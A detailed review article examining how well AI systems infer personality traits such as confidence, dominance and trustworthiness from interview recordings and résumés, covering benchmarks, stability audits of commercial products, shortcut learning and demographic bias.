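These reliabilities count a rater's general harshness as error. Targeted questions made the ratings more reliable for all four traits. For extraversion, agreement with self-reports rose from .38 to .42. Honesty-humility, the closest of the four to trustworthiness, had the lowest reliability and the lowest correlation with self-reports, at .22 (95% interval about .15 to .29, 646 people).

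The correlations for extraversion and conscientiousness are higher than the .30 usual for strangers, perhaps because trained raters with good questions see more. But the conscientiousness question, about a disorganised workspace, is close to a questionnaire item. In Hickman and colleagues' third sample, the conscientiousness question asked people to describe a long project they had managed, or imagine managing one, and the interviewers' ratings correlated only .15 with self-reports. The studies also differed in rater training and questionnaires, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of it, the raters' accuracy came mainly from what people told them about themselves.

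Five professional recruiters separately rated the applicants on four job-related qualities. One was integrity, which covers whether the candidate inspires trust, treats others fairly and has high ethical standards, so it is closer to trustworthiness than any of the personality traits are. The integrity ratings had the lowest reliability in the study, at .32, and only .53 when differences in the recruiters' harshness were not counted as error. The four qualities and the recruiters' overall verdict on the interview reduced to a single underlying dimension, so an integrity rating probably reflects little more than how well the interview went.

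The psychologists' personality ratings explained 18% to 27% of the variation in the recruiters' judgements, while the applicants' self-reports explained only 3% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the psychologists' ratings. However, the comparison favours those ratings because the psychologists and recruiters watched the same videos. An applicant who came across well on video would have scored well with both groups, regardless of how she behaved at work.

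### Words, voice and picture against trained observers

Zhang and colleagues then compared about 25 models on the four targeted traits. They used the psychologists' ratings as labels, so the results do not measure agreement with self-reports. They tested the models on 130 people and reported mean squared error on the 1-to-5 scale, where a lower error is better.

| Input | Best model | Error |
|---|---|---|
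| Words only | PersonalityLLM, a language model tuned for the task | .125 |
| Voice only | Whisper | .190 |
| Picture only | Swin Transformer, an image network | .161 |
| Combined | The winner of the 2025 AVI Challenge | .123 |

Combining the channels improved on the best text model by .002, far too little to matter with 130 test applicants. Some of the voice results are too poor to be informative. A model based on the eGeMAPS acoustic measurements had a squared error of 5.3, but answering 3 for everyone could never give an error above 4, because no rating is more than two points from 3. The model evidently failed to train properly, so its score is not evidence about what the voice reveals.

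The picture-only result is more misleading because its error looks acceptable. Hu and colleagues report the same error of .161 for the Swin Transformer on these interviews, but its average correlation with the observers' ratings was .02. The model couldn't rank applicants, and, as with the ChaLearn accuracies, giving everyone the average score would have produced about the same error.

This allows a rough conversion of errors into correlations. If the predictions are on the right scale and guessing the average gives an error of $\sigma^2$, then

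$$\text{error} = \sigma^2(1-r^2)$$

With $\sigma^2$ at .16, the best combined model's error of .123 corresponds to a correlation of about .5 with the observers.

Li and colleagues won the 2025 AVI Challenge with the combined model in the table. A system that used only the words came second with an error of .137, and the third-placed team had an error of .144. Ten of the fourteen entries had errors above .161. If the test applicants' ratings were about as spread out as those in Hu and colleagues' test, most teams would have done better by submitting the average for everyone. The winning error in 2026 is just as hard to interpret without the error of guessing the average.

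Correlations are more informative, and they depend heavily on how much each person says about the trait. Hu and colleagues tested their system on AVI-Personality, with one question per trait, and on OPVA, an older set of 685 mock interviews with four questions each for extraversion and conscientiousness:

| Trait | AVI-Personality, one question (r) | OPVA, four questions (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | .29 | not tested |
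| Extraversion | .35 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .52 | not tested |
| Conscientiousness | .60 | .74 |

A correlation of .83 with human ratings shows that a model can score extended answers about someone's social behaviour much as trained people do. But in Hickman and colleagues' samples and in AVI-Personality, the human ratings correlated at most .43 with self-reports on any trait. A system can't become much more accurate about the person than the raters are by matching them more closely, unless it also picks up something they miss.

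### Moving to a different set of questions

AVI-Personality and OPVA can also be used to test whether ratings from one interview format help with scoring another. *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds five people with known ratings in one dataset and shows them to three language models as examples. The models then score an applicant from the other dataset, and the system averages their scores. It uses only text, which for the applicant includes written descriptions of the voice and picture as well as the transcript.

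| Method | Error on AVI-Personality | Error on OPVA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | .646 | .252 |
| Three language models, no examples | .405 | .199 |
| The same three models, with five rated examples | .228 | .165 |
| Averaging the ratings of the five examples | .291 | .379 |

Giving the models examples cut their error by 44% in one direction and 17% in the other. The models also did better than a program that averaged the five people's ratings, which suggests that they used the examples as a guide to how human raters judge behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) did worse without examples than three much smaller models together.

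An error of .228 on AVI-Personality is still higher than the error of about .16 that comes from guessing the average for everyone. The system did not know that average, but an employer could learn it by having people rate a few dozen applicants. Much of the improvement may therefore come from teaching the models where human raters place people on the scale, which doesn't help distinguish a conscientious applicant from a careless one.

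The three models sometimes disagreed considerably. Their scores correlated .53 to .74 with one another on AVI-Personality and .75 to .80 on OPVA, and a single model's reliability was as low as .27 for some traits. An applicant's score could therefore depend a good deal on which model the vendor chose. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that two datasets are too few to show that the method works in general. Both datasets also come from people applying for an imaginary management traineeship, so changing the questions is a milder test than changing the job or country would be.

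### Language models reading transcripts without training

The simplest approach is to give a language model the transcript and ask for a score. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews* (2025) reports a test of this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on interviews with 685 people. According to Hu and colleagues, the models judged personality with some validity and gave explanations broadly consistent with psychological theory. In the later AVI-Personality comparison, GPT-4 without training had an error of .638, about five times that of the best tuned text model. Both results can be right if GPT-4, like Qwen3-VL, ranked people better than it placed them on the scale.

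Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, ran a much tougher test, using ordinary conversation and self-reports. They had transcripts of 555 interviews with American adults from studies of coping with difficult events, such as illness or stress at work. The interviewees talked about their daily lives, a recent bad experience and a recent good one, for nearly 3,000 words on average. In the same session they filled in a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each Big Five trait, and 518 gave usable answers. Three language models predicted these answers from the transcripts, without sound or video.

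The highest correlation between a model's scores and the self-reports was .27 for a single item ("tends to be lazy") and .25 for a whole trait (conscientiousness). For extraversion, one model's scores correlated -.10 with the self-reports, and all three models had slightly negative correlations on the item "is outgoing, sociable". Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

The models were very consistent, however. Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on 50 of the interviews, and the reliability of its trait scores ranged from .81 to 1.00. For the item "is generally trusting", it was .92. But the best of the three models produced scores that correlated .15 with people's own answers to that item, explaining about 2% of the variation in them. A vendor could truthfully advertise a reliability of .92 for such a score, and a buyer could easily mistake this for accuracy.

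With only the first 100 words of the transcript, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words, they reached about .22 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and they were no higher with the full transcript. A 30-second answer contains about 75 words, so a model given only the transcript of such a clip has very little evidence about a trait unless the question asks about it directly.

The study probably understates what language models can do. Two-item measures are rough, which lowers correlations with them, and better models have since replaced the modest ones tested. The interviewers also weren't trying to bring out personality. But the human benchmark for extraversion is only about .30, and the best results here were slightly below it, so newer models may have limited room for improvement on interviews like these.

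### How much of this concerns confidence, dominance and trust

None of these studies compared software's scores for confidence or dominance with people's own descriptions of themselves on those traits. The nearest evidence concerns extraversion, a broader trait and the one on which observers' ratings best match self-reports. The correlations were .33 in Hickman and colleagues' samples and .42 in AVI-Personality. Emotional stability is also related to confidence, since anxious speakers seldom seem sure of themselves, but the interviewers' ratings of it correlated only .20 with self-reports.

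W. W. Norton's chapter cites research in which people judged dominance surprisingly well from a glance at a face. Todorov and colleagues were more sceptical about personality judgements from faces in general. Even if the finding about dominance holds, it concerns human viewers, and the research covered here does not show that software trained on viewers' ratings is similarly accurate.

The one direct test of trust is the item "is generally trusting" in the 555 interviews, but being trusting is different from being trustworthy. The closest evidence on trustworthiness are the correlation of .22 between observers' ratings and self-reports of honesty-humility, and the recruiters' ratings of integrity, which were unreliable.

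A higher correlation on honesty-humility would be weaker evidence of accuracy than one on other traits. A dishonest applicant has reason to describe herself as honest both on the questionnaire and on camera, and if she does so convincingly, her self-report, the observers' ratings and the software's score will all agree. A sound test would need a record of what people did when they could have cheated, such as whether they returned money they had received by mistake.

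## What in the recording drives the score, and does it stay stable?

Two models can match strangers' ratings equally well while relying on different features of the recording. One might rely on how steadily the speaker looks at the camera, and the other on a lamp in the shot. Relying on the lamp would be shortcut learning, where a model uses a feature that merely accompanies the label, because training reinforces any feature that reduces the error.

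Suppose raters watch 100 YouTubers and judge 50 of them confident. Experienced YouTubers tend to be at ease on camera and to own a ring light, so 40 of the 50 confident speakers have one, compared with 15 of the other 50. A program that only detects ring lights would correlate about .50 with the ratings, higher than the best model's .44 for confidence on the film reviews. Testing the program on new speakers wouldn't expose the problem if they were YouTubers too. Job applicants sitting at laptops without ring lights would all get the same score, so the program couldn't tell which of them seemed confident.

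*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that links smiling faces with high agreeableness. Strangers make a similar link, so a smile detector may predict their ratings on recordings from any source. But relying on smiles becomes a shortcut when someone uses the score to learn how agreeable the person actually is.

Engineers can remove some shortcuts before training. The MuSe 2024 organisers cropped the video to the face and equalised the volume. This removes the furniture and some differences between microphones, but not glasses or lighting. The winners of the 2026 AVI Challenge used uncropped video, which kept the room in view.

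### Asking models for their evidence

MM-OCEAN, a benchmark that Kang and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether a multimodal language model that rates someone correctly can also find the behaviour that supports the rating. It uses 1,104 of the 15-second ChaLearn clips and treats the crowd's Big Five scores, divided into five levels from "very low" to "very high", as the correct answers.

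To build the questions, the team had a language model list small visible or audible events in each clip, such as a raised eyebrow or a pause, and 24 trained annotators checked the list. They accepted 78% of the events, corrected 15% and deleted 6%. A second model was given the crowd's score for each trait and explained it by citing the listed events. A third turned this material into multiple-choice questions with six options each. The team dropped every question that two text-only models could answer without the video, and experts reviewed the rest. That left 5,320 questions, or about five per clip.

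Each of the 27 models had three tasks:

- Rating: choose a level for each of the five traits.
- Explaining: give reasons for the ratings, which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, marks from 1 to 10.
- Locating evidence: answer the multiple-choice questions, for example about when an expression changes or which trait a gesture supports.

A model passes the rating task on a clip if it gets at least three of the five traits right. It passes the explanation task with an average mark of 7 or more, and the evidence task if it answers at least half of the clip's questions correctly. Kang and colleagues define three failure rates and one success rate from these passes:

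$$\text{Prejudice} = P(\text{evidence failed} \mid \text{rating passed})$$
$$\text{Confabulation} = P(\text{explanation failed} \mid \text{rating passed})$$
$$\text{Integration failure} = P(\text{rating failed} \mid \text{evidence passed})$$
$$\text{Holistic grounding} = P(\text{all three passed})$$

The table gives percentages for the three models with the highest holistic grounding, the best Claude model, the best open-weight model, and an older model for comparison.

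| Model | Trait ratings right | Evidence questions right | Prejudice | Confabulation | Integration failure | Holistic grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 66.5 | 17.2 | 44.7 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 46.4 | 36.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 53.2 | 33.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 46.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 | 48.1 | 41.5 | 54.3 | 40.9 | 15.9 |
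| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 38.3 | 4.5 |

Across all 27 models, the prejudice rate averaged 51%, meaning that models failed the evidence questions on about half of the clips they had rated correctly. Holistic grounding averaged 10% and ranged from 0 to 33.5%.

The ratings are less impressive than they look because 47.5% of the correct answers are "medium". A program that always answered "medium" would therefore be right 47.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five levels. Eight of the 27 models did worse than that program, and Claude Opus 4.6 did less than three percentage points better. Neuroticism, the ChaLearn trait closest to confidence, was by far the hardest for the models. They rated it correctly 38% of the time on average, compared with 53% to 55% for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

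The holistic grounding figure depends heavily on the pass mark for explanations. Raising that mark from 7 to 8 cuts the best model's figure from 33.5% to about 5%, though the order of the models changes little. GPT-4o-mini marked the explanations after seeing the correct trait levels and the list of events but not the video, and its marks were 2.1 to 3.4 points lower when the model's rating was wrong. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the marks track correctness, but a marker who knows the right answer would probably mark down any explanation that led to a wrong one, however well the model had described the person.

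### Does a missed question prove prejudice?

The word "prejudice" overstates what failing this multiple-choice test shows. One sample question asks when a small change of expression occurs and offers six intervals, each 1.2 seconds long. Another gives the coordinates of a small box in the picture and asks what is happening inside it. Someone who correctly sees that a speaker is shy could easily fail both. Models did worst on these types of question, getting 31% right when locating events in the picture and 35% when timing small expressions, compared with 65% on how events led to one another. Guessing would give 17%. The models also saw only frames sampled at regular intervals, so a brief expression could have fallen between two of them.

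The answer key is another weak point. The crowd workers never reported what they had noticed in the clips. Instead, a language model was given the scores and generated reasons for them afterwards. The key therefore contains plausible reasons for the ratings, which may not be the workers' own, and a model that relied on a different but equally good cue would be marked down.

Passing the evidence questions doesn't prove much either, because a model can find a gesture when asked without having used it in its rating. If finding the evidence helped a model rate people, it should rate clips better when it passes the evidence questions. The published figures can be used for a rough check. Gemini 3 Flash gets 64.1% of single trait ratings right, so it would pass the rating task on about 75% of clips if its errors on the five traits were unrelated. It passed on 71% of the clips where it also passed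 the evidence questions. The corresponding expected and observed rates are 61% and 64% for GPT-5.5, and 63% and 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

So finding the evidence seems to have almost nothing to do with rating correctly. The ratings may rest on a general impression, as Kang and colleagues believe, or the questions may ask about details that don't matter for the rating. They acknowledge that a high prejudice rate may partly reflect the choice of cues and wrong options. Their leaderboard has no human results for comparison. If people who agreed with the crowd's ratings also failed half of the questions, a prejudice rate of 51% would be normal.

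Models are improving much faster at finding evidence than at rating. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, correct answers to evidence questions rose from 32% to 66%, while correct ratings rose only from 53% to 56%. Stronger models released since May 2026 probably have lower prejudice rates. That would make their explanations easier to check, but it wouldn't show that the explanations describe how the models arrived at their scores.

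### Changing one detail and scoring again

A more direct test of what drives a score is to change one thing in the recording, keep everything else the same and run the software again. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the Bavarian public broadcaster's reporters did this in 2021 with software from Retorio, a Munich start-up that sells video interviews with personality scores. The team made several hundred clips. For some, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For others, video producers edited existing recordings of a varied group of people so that only one detail differed between versions.

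Scores sometimes changed considerably when details such as glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background changed. The same person could get a completely different personality profile against a different background. The edited clips are the stronger evidence because the face, voice and words are identical in each version. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so small differences in her delivery might explain some of the change in her scores.

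The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, which anyone can try online, scores the user's face on the Big Five personality traits. The scores shift when the user changes the lighting, puts on glasses or applies a filter. Its makers built it as a demonstration, so it shows how such a model can behave but isn't evidence about any product on sale.

Retorio defends its software by saying that it scores impressions. According to its *Video recruitment done right*, the company trained the software on visible behaviour and not on people's descriptions of themselves, so "it measures how they come across". If viewers also find someone more organised in front of a bookshelf, a higher score correctly predicts what viewers think. But it doesn't show an employer whether the applicant is organised, because the bookshelf may not be hers.

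The company also promises that only factors within the applicant's control affect the results. A bookshelf is arguably within the applicant's control, but glasses mostly aren't for someone who needs them to read the questions. A headscarf counts only if one expects applicants to give up a religious practice for an interview, and Retorio says its software does not discriminate by religion.

The broadcaster's test and Retorio's reply leave open whether the software copied a human habit or learned a shortcut of its own. Researchers could find out by showing the edited clips to human raters. If people's ratings shift as much as the software's, the software has learned to judge as people do, including their mistakes. If only the software's scores shift, the software is wrong even about people's impressions, and Retorio's defence fails.

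### Microphones and connections

Human ratings shift with sound quality. Researchers at Yale recorded human and computerised voices reading short scripts, including one by a job applicant, and made some of the recordings sound tinny, as on a bad video call. They recruited more than 5,100 people online to judge the speakers, according to Scientific American. Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*, report that listeners rated the job applicant's employability, on a scale from 0 to 100, at an average of 76.0 with clear sound and 68.5 with tinny sound, although the words were the same. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings.

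Schütze and colleagues then ran their own version with video. They generated 27 talking avatars, each presenting itself for a job as a senior sales manager in about half a minute, and prepared the sound at three levels of quality. When 299 people rated how employable the avatars seemed, the worst sound lowered ratings by 6.4 points compared with the best. The middle level made no significant difference, although it used only about an eighth as much data per second as the best, so ordinary compression seems harmless.

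Sound quality still had a minor influence overall. Across the 54 clips with reduced quality, a standard computer measure of how bad the sound was had a rank correlation of .26 with the ratings. Differences between the avatars' voices may have mattered more, and real applicants' voices may differ more than the avatars' did. Schütze and colleagues also cite earlier work in which glitches in video calls made people judge the other person less favourably.

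These experiments tested people, but software trained on people's ratings could easily pick up the same penalty. A speech recogniser makes more mistakes on distorted sound, so a system that scores mainly the transcript would be scoring some words the applicant never said. Distortion from a bad connection could also register as breathiness or roughness in acoustic measurements of the voice. A vendor could measure these effects with little effort by compressing a few hundred existing recordings and scoring them again.

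### The same file and the same person

Vendors sometimes describe a score as reliable when they mean that the same file gets the same score twice. An employer needs to know something else, namely whether the same person would get a similar score on another day. Suppose the variation in scores has three sources: lasting differences between people ($\sigma_t^2$), differences that belong to the occasion, such as mood, room and camera ($\sigma_o^2$), and randomness in the software ($\sigma_e^2$). Then

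$$R_{\text{same file}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_o^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad R_{\text{another day}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_o^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If stable differences between people account for .50 of the variance in scores, differences between recordings of the same person for .45, and scoring noise for .05, then rescoring the same file gives a reliability of .95, while recording the person again gives .50. Software with no randomness would have a rescoring reliability of 1 even if its scores depended entirely on the lighting. The .92 that Zhu and colleagues found for "is generally trusting" comes from rescoring the same file.

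The clearest evidence on both kinds of stability comes from products that work from text. Rhea, Markey and colleagues audited two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022). Both products infer personality from résumés and social media profiles, and both score DiSC, a model with four styles: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls calculativeness). Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. DiSC's publisher warns against using it to screen job applicants.

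The team bought subscriptions and submitted documents from 94 graduate students in computing and data science. It then compared rank correlations, which measure how well people keep their rank, with a textbook minimum of .90 for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

| What changed | Crystal, lowest to highest trait | Humantic AI, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, same résumé a month later | identical scores | .96 to 1.00 |
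| File format of the résumé | .82 to .92 | .98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | .23 to .53 | .18 to .71 |
| Same LinkedIn account, 7 to 10 months later | .53 to .87 | .23 to .77 |

Dominance was the least stable trait for both products in the last two rows, and for Crystal in the file-format row. Its correlation of .53 over eight to ten months means that two students would swap order about one time in three, compared with about one in seven at a correlation of .90. Changing a résumé from plain text to PDF roughly doubled Crystal's steadiness score for two students and halved it for two others.

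Some of this instability may be legitimate. The students could have rewritten their LinkedIn profiles in the meantime, and the companies could have updated their software. Students in similar fields may also differ little in dominance. Half of them scored 5 or less on dominance in every Crystal run, so tiny differences decided their order. But people competing for the same job are often similar too. Crystal also scored the résumés and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, and a student's personality can't depend on which of the two the software reads.

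The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles overstates how consistent Humantic AI's scores are across the two sources. When a résumé contained a link to a LinkedIn profile, as 57 of the 84 did, the software also drew on the profile. Among the 27 people whose résumés had no link, the correlations between the two sources ran from -.31 to .30, which is about what unrelated scores would give in so small a group.

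Scores from recordings can change for reasons that don't affect documents, such as a cold, a bad night or a different room. Hickman and colleagues tested stability directly by recording the same people on two occasions. The results were mixed for models trained on observers' ratings and poor for models trained on self-reports. Some change between occasions is real, since an applicant may be tense on Tuesday and relaxed on Friday, and a system that predicts impressions should then give her different scores. An employer who wants to measure a lasting trait could average the scores from several recordings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one recording has a reliability of .50, the average of three has a reliability of .75, but few applicants would want to sit three interviews.

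Stable scores can also be wrong. In a test that Gizmodo reported, the journalist Hilke Schellmann, one of the auditors of Humantic AI and Crystal, applied for a made-up job through two interview products. Curious Thing's software gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competence. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. She scored 6 out of 9, and 6 again when she repeated the exercise. MyInterview's software also received the German text, and it returned a personality assessment and rated her a 73% match for the job, in the top half of the applicants, according to an account on downes.ca.

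### Coaching and answers written by AI

An applicant who knows what the software responds to can try to supply it. In a test on text, Rhea and colleagues added only two words, "sneaky" and "adversarial", to a résumé, and this changed the score that Humantic AI gave the linked LinkedIn profile. They were testing the link between the two documents, but an applicant could use flattering words in the same way.

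Interviews scored by language models are probably open to the same approach, because these systems rely mostly on the transcript. If applicants are asked how often their workspace is messy, the conscientious answer is obvious, and a chatbot can write a convincing one, with a story attached, for them to read out. Reading aloud might show in their eyes or flatten their voice, but this would barely affect the score if the system gives little weight to the face and voice.

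Retorio's rule leaves out what applicants can't control. This is fairer to them, but it makes the problem worse because they can change whatever remains for the interview. Lasting signs of personality that are hard to fake, if a recording contains any, are likely to be partly outside a person's control.

Coaching would do little harm to the ranking if everyone got the same amount of it, but uneven coaching can change who gets invited. Suppose uncoached scores follow a bell curve, and half of the applicants, chosen at random, get help that raises their scores by one standard deviation. The scores with and without the coaching would still correlate at about .89, but if the employer invites the top tenth, about 87% of those invited will have had help.

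An experiment could measure this effect for a real product. Researchers would record the same people twice without help, to see how much scores change from day to day, and a third time after coaching or with an AI-written script. If the third set of scores differs from the first two no more than those differ from each other, coaching isn't a serious problem for that product. Researchers would also need to check who gained most, since applicants who already speak well on camera might gain less from a script than those who don't.

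## Are some groups scored differently?

Raters of the 10,000 YouTube clips in the ChaLearn dataset gave women, Black speakers and older people different average scores from men, white speakers and younger people. Software trained on those ratings reproduces at least part of these differences. A difference in averages doesn't prove bias, because groups may behave differently on camera. The scores are biased if two people who behave alike, or have the same personality, get different scores because of their group.

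### Gender, ethnicity and age in the ChaLearn labels

Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, in *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos*, labelled the speakers' gender, apparent ethnicity and apparent age and compared these labels with the crowd's ratings. The correlations between being Black and the ratings ran from -.05 to -.10, which sounds negligible. However, a correlation with membership of a small group is always low, even when the group's average is well below everyone else's. If the group makes up a share $p$ of the clips, the gap in standard deviations is

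$$\text{gap} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

About 55% of the clips show women and 11% show Black speakers, which gives these approximate gaps:

| Rating | Women compared with men | Black speakers compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +.42 | -.22 |
| Openness | +.34 | -.32 |
| Conscientiousness | +.16 | -.24 |
| Emotional stability | +.11 | -.17 |
| Agreeableness | -.05 | -.22 |
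| Worth inviting to an interview | +.14 | -.22 |

The five trait ratings explain 91% of the variation in the interview ratings, so a gap between groups in the traits carries over almost directly to the interview ratings. Conscientiousness counted most and extraversion least, which is probably why women's large lead on extraversion gave them only a small lead in interview ratings. Interview ratings were above average for 56.0% of clips of women and 49.5% of clips of men, and for 53.9% of clips of white speakers and 44.4% of clips of Black speakers.

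Averages for a whole group can hide differences within it. Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues broke down the same ratings by both gender and ethnicity in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*. Raters judged white women more conscientious and less neurotic than white men, but Black women less conscientious and more neurotic than Black men. Of the six combinations of gender and ethnicity, Black women had the lowest average rating for conscientiousness and the highest for neuroticism.

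Among speakers aged 19 to 60, women's chances of getting a high interview rating were highest at 19 to 24 and fell with age, while men's rose steadily. Escalante and colleagues suggest that raters rewarded likability in women and apparent experience and authority in men.

### Stereotypes and real differences

Nobody tested the personalities of the speakers in the YouTube clips or recorded who the raters were, so it is unclear whether these gaps come from the speakers or the raters. The simulated job interviews in the AVI-Personality dataset allow a partial check because the applicants also filled in questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each score is associated with gender, age, education and ethnicity.

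Gender accounted for 13% of the variation in applicants' own reports of their emotionality and 18% of the variation in the psychologists' ratings of it, so the psychologists saw a difference that applicants also described in themselves. For conscientiousness, gender accounted for 0.1% of the variation in self-reports and 1.5% in the ratings. The difference in ratings is equivalent to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. The psychologists may have relied on a stereotype, or men and women with similar habits may have talked about them differently.

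Ethnicity had no significant effect on the ratings from targeted questions or on the recruiters' judgements. This is weak reassurance, because 467 of the 646 applicants were white and the study would often have missed a gap as large as the one in the ChaLearn interview ratings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions aimed at a trait make ratings less sensitive to demographic differences than general questions do. On the four traits that raters scored both ways, the number of significant demographic effects fell only from six to four. Education no longer had a significant effect with the trait questions. Age had no significant effect with general questions, but it affected honesty-humility and conscientiousness with the trait questions.

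### Why a model gains by copying the raters

Engineers train a model to match the ratings, so the model's error falls whenever it reproduces something that affects them, including a stereotype. Suppose one model reproduces every rating perfectly and another does the same except that it removes the average gap between two groups. If $r_g$ is the correlation between group membership and the ratings, the second model's correlation with the ratings is

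$$r = \sqrt{1-r_g^2}$$

For gender and extraversion on ChaLearn, $r_g$ is .207 and the fairer model scores .978 instead of 1. For Black speakers and openness, it scores .995. The fairer model always scores lower, but the difference is too small for an accuracy figure to reveal bias. Teams competing over differences in the third decimal place still have a small incentive to keep the gap between groups.

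Pérez Principi and colleagues tried to use raters' biases to predict their Big Five ratings. They trained separate networks to estimate each speaker's facial expression, attractiveness, age, gender and ethnicity, then gave the estimates to a model that predicted the ratings. Adding expression to the picture improved predictions most, followed by attractiveness and age. Their best system combined all three with the picture and sound and had an accuracy of .917, compared with about .88 for giving everyone the average score. The speakers whom raters scored highest on each trait also tended to be more attractive, except on neuroticism, where they tended to be less attractive.

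The winning system in the 2017 ChaLearn competition didn't receive age as an input but still reproduced the raters' age pattern. For men over 25, its invitation rates were very close to the raters'. For women, its rates also rose and then fell with age, but they peaked at 25 to 32, while the raters' peaked at 19 to 24.

### Unbalanced samples and ready-made components

Of the ChaLearn clips, 86% show white speakers, 11% Black speakers and 3% Asian speakers. Training reduces a model's average error, and errors on a small group barely affect that average. If a model's error were 50% higher for Asian speakers than for everyone else, its overall error would rise by only 1.5%. The model may also learn a pattern from the majority that doesn't hold for other groups. For example, a model trained only on ratings of white speakers would learn that women seem more emotionally stable than men, but the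 crowd rated Black women as less emotionally stable than Black men on average.

Many systems reuse networks trained for other purposes, such as recognising faces. A model can use gender and ethnicity even when they are left out of its inputs, because it can infer them from the picture. On the ChaLearn clips, Pérez Principi and colleagues' networks recognised gender and ethnicity from the face with a score of .90 each, where 1 is perfect. The winner of the 2025 AVI Challenge included applicants' gender and age in the text given to its language model.

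The way the ChaLearn organisers divided the clips into training and test sets makes appearance even more useful to a model. Escalante and colleagues report that 84% of the test clips come from a video that also supplied a training clip. A model can therefore do well partly by recognising faces from training, so its accuracy on new people is probably lower.

Extra channels add more of this information. According to *FairSSL* (2025), Booth and colleagues found in 2021 that using several channels in automated video interviews made predictions slightly better but less fair. The small gain isn't worth the loss of fairness if the words alone predict nearly as well, as they did on the AVI interviews.

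### Speech recognition and accents

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and interview software often scores the transcript. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether those mistakes change the scores. They used mock video interviews with two groups, one of 1,014 people and one of 414. They transcribed every interview with one human method and four automatic ones, and trained scoring models on each set of transcripts. They compared people who spoke English as a second language with those who didn't, people of colour with white people, and men with women.

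The commercial speech recognisers showed significant bias in nearly all the comparisons, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. Each group's average score from the model was close to its average human rating, and the model's scores followed the human ratings about equally well in each group. A few wrongly transcribed words probably matter little in a long answer.

This test used human ratings as its benchmark, so if raters marked down a foreign accent and the model copied them, the test would show no new bias. The result is also less reassuring for short clips. A 30-second clip contains about 75 words, and a speech recogniser that gets one word in five wrong would transcribe only 60 of them correctly.

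### Removing bias from a model

One way to reduce bias is adversarial training, which Yan and colleagues applied to personality assessment in 2020. Engineers add a second network to predict the speaker's group from the model's internal numbers, and they penalise the model whenever that prediction is correct. This trains the model to use features that predict the ratings without revealing the group.

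Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, tried a different method, called DCAN. Its starting point is that demographic group affects both what a recording looks and sounds like and what rating the speaker receives, which creates a misleading link between the two. An ordinary prediction for a recording $X$ implicitly weights each group $c$ by how likely it is given the recording. DCAN aims to weight each group by its overall share of the data instead:

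$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

To approximate this, the system stores an average set of features for each combination of race, gender and age, and mixes a weighted blend of these into every clip's features. A second step uses clusters of training clips to do something similar for unrecorded influences, such as mood.

| On ChaLearn | Best earlier model | DCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .920 | .921 |
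| Correlation with the ratings | .730 | .738 |
| Gap between genders | .070 | .058 |
| Gap between races | .183 | .175 |
| Gap between age groups | .394 | .352 |

DCAN narrowed all the gaps without losing accuracy, but the race gap shrank by only about 4%. It shrank more among people the raters had scored high, from .149 to .091. The team also tested DCAN on 839 videos of students, where the overall gap was 20% smaller than with the best earlier model.

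Zhu, Wei and colleagues define a gap as the difference between groups' average predicted scores, but the gaps in the table seem too large for that definition. ChaLearn's average ratings of Black and white speakers differ by only about .05, and a gap of .35 between age groups would be more than two standard deviations. The published figures may be differences in the share of people who scored high, or may come from very small groups.

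DCAN's slight rise in accuracy is also a reason to doubt that it removed the raters' stereotypes. By the formula above, removing them should make a model match the raters' scores slightly less well. Much of DCAN's success may instead come from ordinary improvements in prediction. A convincing test would compare its scores with something other than the same raters' opinions.

### The same words in different voices

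Some newer language models process sound directly, without a transcript, so the speaker's voice can affect their answers. Researchers can measure this effect by giving a model the same sentence in different voices. Most of these experiments examine how the model treats or describes the speaker and do not ask it for a trait score.

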